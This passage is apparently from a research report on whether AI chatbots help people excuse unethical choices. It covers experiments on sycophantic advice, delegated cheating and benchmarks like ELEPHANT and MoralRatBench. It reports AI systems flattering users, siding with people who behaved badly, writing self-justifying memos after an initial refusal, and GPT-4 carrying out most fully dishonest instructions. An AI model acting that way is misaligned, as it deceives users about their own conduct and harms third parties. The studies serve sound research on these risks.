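The same thing can happen with the expense claim. Suppose the employee starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her claim was fair. She assumes that each consideration an impartial adviser mentioned would have an 80% chance of favouring her if the claim was fair and a 40% chance if it wasn't. If a chatbot gives her three separate considerations in her favour, each one doubles the odds that the claim was fair, raising them from even to 8 to 1, or about 89%. But if the chatbot mentions only points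 that favour the user, she would have heard three such points whether or not the claim was fair, so she should still think the chance is 50%. Her arithmetic and the facts are correct, but she wrongly treats the chatbot as impartial, as did many of the people who called sycophantic models fair.

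## Experiments on how AI advice changes choices with money at stake

If one-sided advice makes people surer of what they already favoured, they might also act on it more boldly. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in a preregistered experiment with real payments and a comparison group who decided without AI, which the experiments on quarrels lacked. Their chatbot mostly raised points in the user's favour, but people moved away from their first leaning after talking to it. Other experiments with money at stake are less reassuring, including one in which a single paragraph of AI advice made people lie more.

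### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. Other economists had assembled the set for earlier research, so Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't pick tasks that suited a particular result. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as dividing money with a stranger. In most tasks, the choice could determine a real bonus, usually of a few dollars.

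After reading about a decision, participants stated their initial leaning. In the dictator game, for example, they chose between "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". They then either decided straight away or first chatted with an AI for about three minutes. The AI was either an ordinary version, whose instructions imitated a product like ChatGPT, or a more sycophantic version with one extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Every participant experienced all three conditions, in different tasks.

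To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations that might come up and had another AI model record which ones the chatbot raised. The ordinary AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it favoured the user's leaning, and about 62% of its points supported that leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were 59 percentage points and 77%.

### How the advice changed choices

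*Polarization* in this experiment is the gap between the average choices of people who leaned opposite ways. Advice that narrows the gap causes *depolarization*. Conlon and Schwardmann called one option in each task "up", such as sending a substantial amount, and the other "down". They then estimated

choice of *i* = *α* + *β*₀*U*ᵢ + *β*₁*T*ᵢ*U*ᵢ + *β*₂*T*ᵢ*D*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ.

Here *U*ᵢ is 1 if person *i* leaned up, *D*ᵢ is 1 if she leaned down, *T*ᵢ is 1 if she talked to the AI, and *ε*ᵢ covers everything else that affects her choice. The gap without AI is *β*₀. The AI changes the choices of people who leaned up by *β*₁ and of people who leaned down by *β*₂, so

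change in polarization = *β*₁ − *β*₂.

The results, in standard deviations, were:

| | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on people who leaned up (*β*₁) | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Effect on people who leaned down (*β*₂) | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in polarization | −0.216 | −0.033 |

Without AI, the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the ordinary AI closed about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic version barely changed the gap. Sycophancy therefore cancelled the depolarization but didn't make people more extreme than they would have been without a chat.

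The figure of 0.216 is probably a little too high because three of the tasks, including the prisoner's dilemma, had only two options. Someone who leans towards cooperating and then cooperates can't become any more cooperative, so any change of mind brings the groups closer together. When the researchers replaced these choices with how certain people were about which option was better, the gap narrowed by 0.14 instead.

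Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and few predicted the result. About 85% correctly predicted that the AI would be sycophantic, but 82.3% expected a sycophantic AI to push people further apart. Only six predicted both that the AI would bring people together and that sycophancy would work against this.

### Why a one-sided adviser can bring people together

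Even a biased adviser can mention something new. Suppose a woman wants to keep her money, and an AI gives her three reasons to keep it and two to share it. If she had already thought of the three reasons to keep it but neither of the reasons to share it, the only new points favour sharing.

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a similar explanation, and the data fit it fairly well. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary AI. The gap narrowed less when a larger share of the AI's points favoured the user, and this share predicted choices better than flattery did. Depolarization was no greater on tasks where people spent longer, which fits the finding that extra time alone hardly affects cooperation or giving.

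The experiment also made it easy for the AI to be useful. Participants opened with a ready-made message that described the decision and their leaning in neutral terms, and only about 14% edited it. An employee who starts by telling a chatbot about her unpaid evenings gives it a more slanted account. Participants could also earn a bonus for an engaged conversation.

The more sycophantic AI did have one effect that the excuse hypothesis predicts. Participants rated how sure they were that the best choice lay on one side or the other. Compared with people who had no chat, those who talked to the sycophantic version became more confident in the direction they already favoured, and the gap in confidence between the two groups widened by 0.12 standard deviations. Their choices hardly changed. The confidence result covers all 30 tasks, including tax estimates and investments, so it isn't direct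 evidence about guilt or self-justification.

### Agreement and generosity

Depolarization is not the same as moral improvement. Suppose that, without advice, people who lean towards generosity give $2.00 in a dictator game and people who lean towards selfishness give $0.50. If the two groups are equally large, the same fall in polarization could have very different consequences for the recipients:

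| | Generous leaning | Selfish leaning | Gap | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $1.25 |
| Both groups change | $1.80 | $0.70 | $1.10 | $1.25 |
| Only generous people change | $1.60 | $0.50 | $1.10 | $1.05 |
| Only selfish people change | $2.00 | $0.90 | $1.10 | $1.45 |

Eight of the 30 tasks involved moral or social concerns. These six are the closest to questions of everyday ethics:

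| Task | The choice | The "up" option |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | How much of $3 to send to a stranger, who gets double the amount with 90% probability and otherwise nothing | Send a substantial amount |
| Public goods game | How much of $3 to put into a pot that grows by 20% before three players split it | Contribute a significant amount |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect: $4 each if both cooperate, $2 each if neither does, and $8 for a player who defects alone, leaving the other $1 | Cooperate |
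| Fairness | How much of a contest winner's $3 to give to the loser, when there is a 25% chance that a coin flip decided the winner | Send more to the loser |
| Disclosure | Whether to tell a customer that an investment is poor | Reveal the quality |
| Carbon offset | The smallest payment to accept instead of an offset for one metric ton of carbon dioxide | Ask for a larger payment |

In the disclosure task, the investment's quality is 5 out of 20, and the participant earns 15 cents for every point in the customer's estimate. Telling the truth therefore earns 75 cents. If the participant hides the quality and the customer guesses 10, the participant earns $1.50, and the customer gets $2.25 instead of $3.

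Conlon and Schwardmann report the change in polarization for each task, but they give each group's change only for the eight moral tasks combined. In those tasks, the ordinary AI raised choices by 0.10 standard deviations among people who leaned down and by 0.03 among people who leaned up. If equal numbers leaned each way, the average choice rose by about 0.06. Chance could explain all of these changes, as well as the fall in polarization of only 0.07 in these tasks. The evidence that AI reduces polarization is therefore good for the 30 tasks as a whole but weak for the moral ones.

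In most of the eight tasks, "up" is the more generous, cooperative or open choice, so the results look most like the last row of the table of gifts, where selfish people change and generous people don't. The carbon offset task is an exception because the researchers mislabelled the buttons. People who care about the climate should ask for more money to give up an offset, but the labels linked a small payment with valuing the offset more. Most participants seem to have followed the labels. Those whose chats showed the most concern for the environment asked for $1.61 on average, and those whose chats showed the least asked for $4.18. Leaving this task out makes the overall depolarization only slightly larger, but including it makes the average for the moral tasks harder to interpret.

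The more sycophantic AI raised choices in the moral tasks by 0.14 standard deviations among people who leaned toward a higher choice, which was statistically significant, and by 0.06 among people who leaned toward a lower one, which wasn't. Flattery and agreement can apparently encourage a generous impulse as well as a selfish one. There was no sign in these tasks that either version of the AI made people more selfish on average.

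Two conversations about the public goods game illustrate how the AI versions differed. Both participants leaned towards contributing little. One contributed $1.61 after the ordinary AI told them that everyone ends up with less if everyone holds back, and suggested a moderate amount. The other complained to the sycophantic version that people often let you down, and contributed nothing after it replied that keeping the money seemed reasonable. The researchers picked these chats as examples, so they don't show how people typically responded.

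### Demand for sycophancy

To see how typical their ordinary AI was, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model made more points for the user's leaning than against it, but 35 of the 54 were less sycophantic than the ordinary AI, and all were less sycophantic than the other version. Models have shown no clear trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. The comparison covers only first replies, so it could miss models that become more sycophantic as a conversation goes on.

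Participants didn't want more sycophancy either. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but they are in the opposite direction from those found by Cheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred sycophantic replies. That research compared sycophantic replies with ones that disapproved of what the user had done, whereas the ordinary chatbot here was already fairly agreeable. People may enjoy some agreement but gain nothing from more. If so, companies would have little reason to increase or reduce sycophancy.

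The gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly (0.26) than among the rest (0.10), which suggests that heavy users were not more susceptible. People were less interested in talking to the AI about moral tasks than about other tasks. They wanted it most for tasks that were complex or had a correct answer.

### Splitting £97 with a charity

Maier and colleagues studied one moral decision in more depth: how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. The AI adviser was ChatGPT-5.5, and the researchers truthfully told all participants what kind of adviser they had.

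| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another person | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| Nobody | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. But the title of the paper says that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, and the data don't quite establish that. People who talked to the AI gave £4.6 less than people who had no advice. The published test statistic for this difference is −1.59, which implies a standard error of 4.6 ÷ 1.59, or about £2.9. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

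−4.6 ± 1.97 × 2.9, or about −£10.3 to +£1.1.

The result is compatible with anything from a one-third reduction in donations to an increase of about 4%, including no effect, so any improvement from the AI in this setting was probably small. That is discouraging because the AI often told people what the charity does, which might be expected to increase donations.

The comparison between AI advice and no advice also has a flaw. Participants who received advice first stated how much they expected to give, while those without advice went straight to their final decision. Naming a figure may have made people reluctant to change it, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect this extra step. In the two groups with advisers, the first figure accounted for roughly 69% of the variation in final donations. The comparison between AI and human advice avoids this problem because both groups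 named a figure first, and the gap there was only £2.5.

People who talked to the AI were not significantly more confident in their decisions than people without advice. Those who asked their adviser more questions about ethics tended to change their donation more, up or down, but this pattern was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Maier and colleagues also asked the model directly how it would split the money, both as a participant and as an adviser. It gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it suggested a sum to a user, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisers suggested. The researchers think the model adapted to the user's point of view.

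This may have made the advice weaker, but asking people to give everything might not have worked better. In the model by Bénabou and colleagues, people ignore an adviser who demands too much. The sums the AI suggested were already well above what people gave on average.

### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

AI advice clearly changed behaviour in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 367 people to write advice for someone doing the die-roll task. Some writers could earn £3 if a reader reported honestly, and others could earn it if a reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small and now very old language model, to produce similar advice.

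Another 1,817 people read one piece of advice or none and then did the task. Each point was worth 50p, though the researchers paid only one in ten participants for it. People who received no advice reported 3.98 on average, above the honest average of 3.5. These are the averages for people who read advice without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it:

| | AI advice | Human advice |
|---|---|---|
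| Encouraging honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Encouraging dishonesty | 4.59 | 4.58 |

Dishonest AI advice raised the share of people who reported rolling a six from 21% to 32%, when about 17% would be expected by chance. Honest AI advice made no noticeable difference. Dishonest advice still inflated reports when people were told that an AI had written it. Their reported rolls averaged 4.61, compared with the 3.5 expected from a fair die.

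This result is the clearest support for the excuse hypothesis among experiments that used real payments and included a group that received no advice. Dishonest advice may have had more effect than honest advice because it made lying seem permissible, whereas participants already knew they should be honest. Participants who had read dishonest advice rated lying as more justifiable than those who had read honest advice (41 compared with 28 out of 100) and thought it was more common. But they gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

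The experiment doesn't rule out that advice to be honest may help. Reports made without advice were 0.48 points above the honest average, and the confidence interval for the effect of honest AI advice includes a reduction of 0.28 points, more than half of that excess. The advice was also a fixed text that couldn't respond to a reader's doubts, and some of the writers had a financial reason to promote lying. A chatbot would rarely tell the employee so bluntly to lie about the taxi, though it might reassure her in subtler ways.

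Advice can also serve as an excuse to other people. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior*, evaluators could penalise people for acting selfishly. They were more lenient if the person had received selfish advice than with no advice, and harsher if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Penalties were similar whether the advice came from an AI or a human, although evaluators held people more responsible for selfish acts when it came from an AI. Citing a chatbot's selfish advice may therefore reduce punishment, as excuses do in Bénabou and colleagues' model.

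### Human and AI advice in economic games

Maier and colleagues and Leib and colleagues found little difference between the effects of human and AI advice, but Babin and Chauhan's *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2026) found one. It used the dictator game, the public goods game and the *stag hunt*, in which two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. According to the abstract of its 2024 version, players cooperated and contributed more after human advice than after AI advice. They also preferred human advice and were more willing to pay for it.

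The difference may come from what the advisers wrote. Human advisers gave more specific advice and appealed more to social norms, while the AI guided players through the reasoning and emphasised risk and strategy. In a stag hunt, a player who dwells on the risk of cooperating alone has a good reason not to cooperate. This resembles the Swedish experiment in which people told to use their brains cooperated less than people told to use their hearts. Babin and Chauhan also offer moral wiggle room and the AI's limited empathy as explanations.

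Human advice may have made people more generous, so a gap between the effects of human and AI advice doesn't show that the AI made anyone more selfish. The AI was at least two years older than the one that discussed the £97 with participants, and newer models may give different advice.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

In all these experiments, people received advice and then acted for themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes 13 experiments on what happens when people have a machine act for them. In the first, 597 people earned one cent for each point reported across ten die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

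| How participants handled the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. A dial setting between the two extremes is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false report, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

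Köbis and colleagues argue that delegation makes cheating feel less wrong. A person who turns a dial towards profit never has to say "report a six when I roll a two". This gives her something like moral wiggle room, because she can leave her request unclear. But honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when people had to spell out every false report, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

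When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they were no more likely to ask a machine than a person. The two differed more in how often they complied. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that GPT-4 carried out 93% of fully dishonest instructions, compared with 42% for human agents, who could earn a bonus for complying. In a task where people declared income and paid a 35% tax to the Red Cross, the figures were 61% and 26%. Participants did ask for slightly more cheating from machines in the tax task, telling them to declare 82.9% of income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

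We can learn little from these findings about whether help with reasoning improves conduct, because the machine gave people no facts, arguments or verdicts. It let them profit from a lie without telling it themselves. An employee who asks a chatbot whether her taxi claim was fair still has to decide what to do. If she tells an AI agent to "claim back as much as possible" and it invents a taxi fare, she may never consider whether the claim is fair. Advice and delegation can overlap when the same assistant discusses a decision and then carries it out, and people could then use what looks like advice to avoid responsibility.

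### Why paid choices and stated intentions give different impressions

The experiments by Conlon and Schwardmann and by Maier and colleagues look much less worrying than those by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a relationship. The choice of comparison group explains at least part of the difference. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they would have found that the more sycophantic one left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart, and they might have concluded that sycophancy polarizes choices. Comparison with a group that had no chat shows that the ordinary AI brought people closer together and the sycophantic one mostly did not. Cheng and colleagues' two chatbots differed even more from each other. But Leib and colleagues' experiment shows that including a group without advice doesn't guarantee a mild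 result.

People in a quarrel are also judging something they have already done. To apologise, they have to admit that they behaved badly, which changing one's mind about a donation doesn't require. This explanation is plausible and would fit the earlier evidence that reasons rarely move people who have already committed themselves. However, none of these researchers tested it by varying only whether people had already acted. They could do so by letting people keep money at a stranger's expense, having them talk to a chatbot, and then giving them a chance to send some of it back.

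The other person matters too, though perhaps more because of the information the chatbot has about her than because she is a friend. In a dictator game, the rules specify exactly what the recipient will get, but in a quarrel the chatbot gets only one side's account and can easily leave out the other person's point of view. Caring about a friend could have the opposite effect, since it should make people harder to talk out of an apology.

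Small stakes are a weaker explanation, because dishonest advice changed what Leib and colleagues' participants reported even though they had at most £3 at stake and a one in ten chance of receiving it. Larger sums might still make people keener to find excuses, since they need few when generosity costs a dollar or two.

Finally, a rating is easier to change than a choice that costs money. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic AI made people surer of their leaning without making their choices more extreme, which suggests that this difference matters. Sycophancy may affect how justified people feel more readily than what they do. If so, the two sets of results are less contradictory than they look, and some of the people who told Cheng and colleagues that they were less willing to apologise might still have apologised when they next saw the other person.

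The employee's £38 is as small as the sums in the games, but in other ways her situation is closer to a quarrel. She has already taken the money, she knows the colleague whose budget it came from, and the chatbot has only her account of what happened.

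## Tests of AI models and records of how people use them

Whether the employee ends a chat with a better excuse depends on what the chatbot writes when she looks for one. Researchers can study this without participants by sending the same requests to several models and scoring the replies. Developers can also analyse records of real conversations to see what people ask for and how the chatbot replies.

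### Requests for a justification

In 1957, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza asked how young people could steal when they knew it was wrong. According to their *neutralization theory*, people find reasons why a rule doesn't apply to what they are about to do. Sykes and Matza described five techniques: denying responsibility, denying that anyone was hurt, claiming that the victim deserved it, attacking the people who object, and appealing to loyalty towards friends or family. Later criminologists added others, including the idea that good deeds make up for bad ones. The employee uses this one when she treats her unpaid evenings as making up for the taxi fare. Sykes and Matza thought that these reasons often come before the act and make it possible. If so, a chatbot that supplied one beforehand could change what someone does.

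In *Beyond Overt Harm*, Miller, Meservy and Hart (2026) used this theory to build MoralRatBench, a *benchmark*, or standard set of test prompts. It combines 12 neutralization techniques with 20 workplace scenarios and five output formats, which makes 1,200 two-turn cases for each model. Another 40 scenarios contain ethical requests, so that a model can't look good by refusing everything.

Suppose a sales manager has told a client that an order is on schedule, though he knows it will be three weeks late. He asks a chatbot for a memo telling his team that he did it to protect their jobs. One chatbot writes the memo and adds a line about leaders who put their people first. Another replies that protecting the team is a decent aim but doesn't justify letting the client plan around a false date. It offers to draft a message to the client giving the real date and proposing to send part of the order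 early. The manager might then insist that he only wants help with the wording, and the second chatbot might write the memo anyway.

Miller and colleagues tested eight leading models and found that their resistance to such requests varied substantially. Models sometimes refused at first but complied later. They were also worse at resisting techniques framed in moral language, like the manager's appeal to his team's jobs. This is a bad sign if the excuse hypothesis is right, because the most respectable excuses should best protect a person's self-image. But a request that mentions loyalty or fairness may also be sincere, so it is hard to say how often a model should refuse.

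Models also differ in how readily they help users break moral rules. The Decoder reports on a benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a deontological principle, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. A user refused by one chatbot can try another. A model that refuses to help with an act might also still help justify it, for example by declining to forge a taxi receipt but explaining why the fare was owed.

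All these scores describe text, so they can't show whether the manager would have kept deceiving the client if he hadn't had his memo, or whether a refusal would have led him to tell the truth.

### Protecting the user's self-image

People rarely ask for an excuse as openly as the manager does. More often they describe a situation in a way that already favours them. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark to measure how models respond to such descriptions. The paper defines *social sycophancy* as protecting a user's "face" too much. "Face" is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A reply can protect it by approving of the user, or by holding back criticism and unwelcome advice.

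The team sent 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice to eight models and compared the replies with answers people had given:

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking, not changing the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

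After some bad falls and a near miss with a car while longboarding, one person asked how to become more fearless. A human answer suggested that the fear was useful. Offering tips on courage would mean accepting the person's assumption that the fear was the problem. Similarly, the employee might ask how to stop feeling guilty about an expense claim, and a chatbot that suggested breathing exercises would help her keep the £38 without defending the claim.

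The fifth behaviour was siding with people who had behaved badly. The models cleared the poster in an average of 42% of 2,000 Reddit posts whose top comment blamed the poster, and the rates for individual models ranged from 18% to 65%.

Some of what ELEPHANT counts is ordinary tact. For example, telling an anxious person that her anxiety is understandable doesn't excuse anything. Reddit's verdicts are also an imperfect standard, especially when people disagree. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgements with the spread of human opinion on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models matched people's judgements only where most people agreed.

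A later version of ELEPHANT relies less on crowd judgments. It gives a model the same conflict twice, once from each person's side, and counts the model as morally sycophantic if it tells both people they are not at fault. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks about the same evening. This is a better test of whether a model just agrees with whoever is asking. However, the model has to answer either "at fault" or "not at fault", so it would also count as sycophantic if it judged that neither person had done much wrong.

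Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used this version in a preregistered comparison of two ways to reach a model. Most researchers use an *application programming interface* (API), which lets software send prompts directly to a model, but most of the public uses a company's website or app. These are the shares of results that counted as sycophantic, pooled across validation, indirectness, accepting the user's framing and moral sycophancy:

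| Model | Through the API | On the consumer site |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

ChatGPT cleared both sides of a conflict 24 percentage points more often on its website than through its API. Companies may give their consumer versions extra instructions to be warm, though the comparison can't identify the cause. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy had tested models mainly through APIs, so published rates may understate what ordinary users encounter. The difference ran the other way for DeepSeek, which cleared both sides 82.3% of the time through the API but only 43.0% on its website.

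### How models choose for themselves

A chatbot that acts selfishly in games might also give selfish advice. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play the four-player public goods game, the dictator game and several others, 100 times each. They compared *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, with models from the same companies that answer more directly.

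| Models (direct, then reasoning) | Cooperated in public goods game | Average share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

Li and Shirado, who took their title from the 2012 paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak, concluded that models share a human tendency to become greedier when they think. Larger experiments have mostly not found that tendency in people, so the models may differ from most people in this respect.

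Reasoning also had different effects on different models. Claude cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it. GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when it worked through 15 steps, but it had written those steps itself. Li and Shirado describe a shorter list that ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", and a model that reasons towards that goal will naturally keep its money. As in Bear and Rand's model, the effect of deliberation depends on what the agent is trying to work out.

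Over ten rounds, groups of four o1 models earned 740 points on average, while groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 did better than GPT-4o by free-riding, but the group as a whole earned less.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found a similar contrast between GPT-4o, which cooperated excessively, and the reasoning model o3-mini, which came closer to maximising its own payoff, but those models are old too. A newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, gave the whole £97 to a malaria charity every time in the experiment by Maier and colleagues. This is a reason to doubt that newer models are generally selfish, although giving to charity is a different decision from contributing to a pot when others may free-ride.

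ChatGPT-5.5 suggested that users give much less than it gave as a player, so a model's own choices can be a poor guide to its advice. A model playing a game can't spend its winnings and has no user to please.

For *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested 285 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 13 moral dilemmas and nine *collective action problems*, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than the people were in the collective action problems, but in the dilemmas they showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good.

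A second experiment, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not show this bias. If it extended to the taxi claim, a model might answer "no" both when the employee asked whether she should repay the £38 and when she asked whether she should keep it. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

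Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that researchers looking for the source of the biases found them in the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 but not in a version without chatbot training. Training a model to give replies that people like may therefore have made its moral advice less consistent. The researchers didn't test whether the biased advice influenced anyone.

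Results like these can depend on wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could affect models' moral judgements. Running one prompt 100 times, as Li and Shirado did, shows how consistently a model responds to that prompt, but rewording the game might produce a different result.

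### Guidance in real conversations

Benchmarks use requests that researchers have chosen, often because the user was in the wrong. Anthropic instead analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. Another Claude model judged whether Claude was sycophantic, for example by praising an idea more than it deserved or abandoning its position when the user objected. It found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

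These rates are much lower than most of ELEPHANT's, but the two sets of rates aren't comparable. Many people who ask Claude about a relationship have probably done nothing wrong, so agreeing with them isn't sycophantic. An automatic judge may also miss cases of sycophancy because, like Claude, it has only the user's side of the story.

Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%). This fits the finding by Miller and colleagues that a first refusal may not last. Part of the gap may come from the definition of sycophancy, which includes abandoning a position under pressure, something Claude can do only when a user pushes back.

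Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships and trained newer models on them. It then tested the models by giving them real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic and having them continue as if they had written the earlier replies. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The test is demanding because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. But if some of the sycophantic replies came from Opus 4.6, the test targeted that model's particular weaknesses, which would make Opus 4.7 look better by comparison. Anthropic also changed other things between the two models, and acknowledges that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

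*Who's in Charge?* looked for rarer and more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One of them is *value judgement distortion potential*, which arises when users hand over moral judgements to an AI, so that its values could replace their own. In a moderate case, a user might regularly ask Claude whether she is a good person. In a severe case, she might write that she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases.

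The study also looked for distorted beliefs and for actions that users had largely delegated to Claude. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. In one group of severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users nearly always asked for such verdicts and rarely disputed them.

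This measure depends on who makes the judgement, whether or not the judgement is right. If the employee kept asking Claude whether she was a good person and repaid the £38 because it told her to, the conversation could count as potentially distorting even though she had behaved better. If Claude helped her work out her own values and she kept the money, the conversation might not count.

The study found no case in the 1.5 million conversations where a user's value judgements had demonstrably been distorted, but it could detect one only if the user expressed something like regret in the same conversation. It found signs of delegated actions that went against users' values in 0.018% of conversations. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then expressed regret with comments such as "it wasn't me". People who are pleased with a new excuse have no reason to express regret,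 so this method would miss the people the excuse hypothesis describes.

People who rated their conversations gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, in which people preferred sycophantic replies, but not with Conlon and Schwardmann's results. People choose which conversations to rate, so the ratings may not represent users in general. The study also tested a *preference model*, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will favour. When it was used to select replies, the share that were potentially distorting changed little.

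### Whether people act on the advice

A chat log usually ends before the user acts. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, addressed this by contacting people again two to three weeks later. They had 2,302 adults in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal question said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

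People followed advice about serious matters almost as readily, with more than 60% saying they had acted on advice that was hard to reverse or had large consequences. Giving the model background information about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations that contained more flattery, although sycophancy as a whole made no clear difference.

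AI didn't necessarily change what three-quarters of people did, because some may have taken the same steps without advice. We can't tell how many from the comparison with the hobby group, because that group received advice about something else. Someone who already meant to apologise to her sister would count as having followed the chatbot's advice if it agreed with her, and so would someone who already meant not to apologise and was told she had nothing to be sorry for.

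Participants also reported their own behaviour, and people can greatly overstate how well they behave, as the professors did when they claimed to answer every student email. Luettgau and colleagues didn't measure whether the advice was ethical or how it affected anyone else.

The researchers did measure well-being. People who had discussed a personal question felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but there was no difference by the follow-up. This is weak evidence about whether they behaved better, because an employee who repays £38 and admits to a false claim could easily feel worse for a few weeks than one who has found a good reason to keep the money.

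## What the findings imply for the design of AI assistants

Training and instructions largely determine whether an assistant agrees with a user, objects, or asks a question. Developers therefore have to decide how it should respond when a user describes a situation in a way that already favours one answer.

Suppose a man is finishing a report on customer complaints. A colleague spent a month collecting and sorting the data before she moved to another team, and he has done everything since. He asks a chatbot whether it is fair to leave her name off, and asks it to write a note to his manager explaining why he is the only author.

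An affirming assistant tells him he carried the project and writes the note. A preaching assistant tells him that taking credit for others' work is wrong and that he must add her name. A balanced assistant asks what she did and how the firm usually credits people, mentions that she will probably see the report, and suggests a line crediting her for the data. It helps him finish the report whatever he decides, but won't write a note implying that he collected the data himself.

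The affirming reply would probably make him more confident and, judging by Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, less willing to make it up to her later. It is less clear whether the reply would change what he does with her name.

In *Moral suasion and charitable giving* (Balafoutas and Rezaei, 2022), participants read a message from another participant, then chose whether to include a charity donation in a payment. Arguments from consequences or from moral duty raised the donation rate, but simply telling people to donate did not. A preaching reply might therefore work better if it gave reasons. Researchers have tested parts of the balanced reply, but mostly without a chatbot and not in this combination.

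### Raising considerations against the user's leaning

People look harder for reasons that support their own side, so an assistant can help by mentioning what they missed. In this case, it might point out that every chart in the report depends on the colleague's data.

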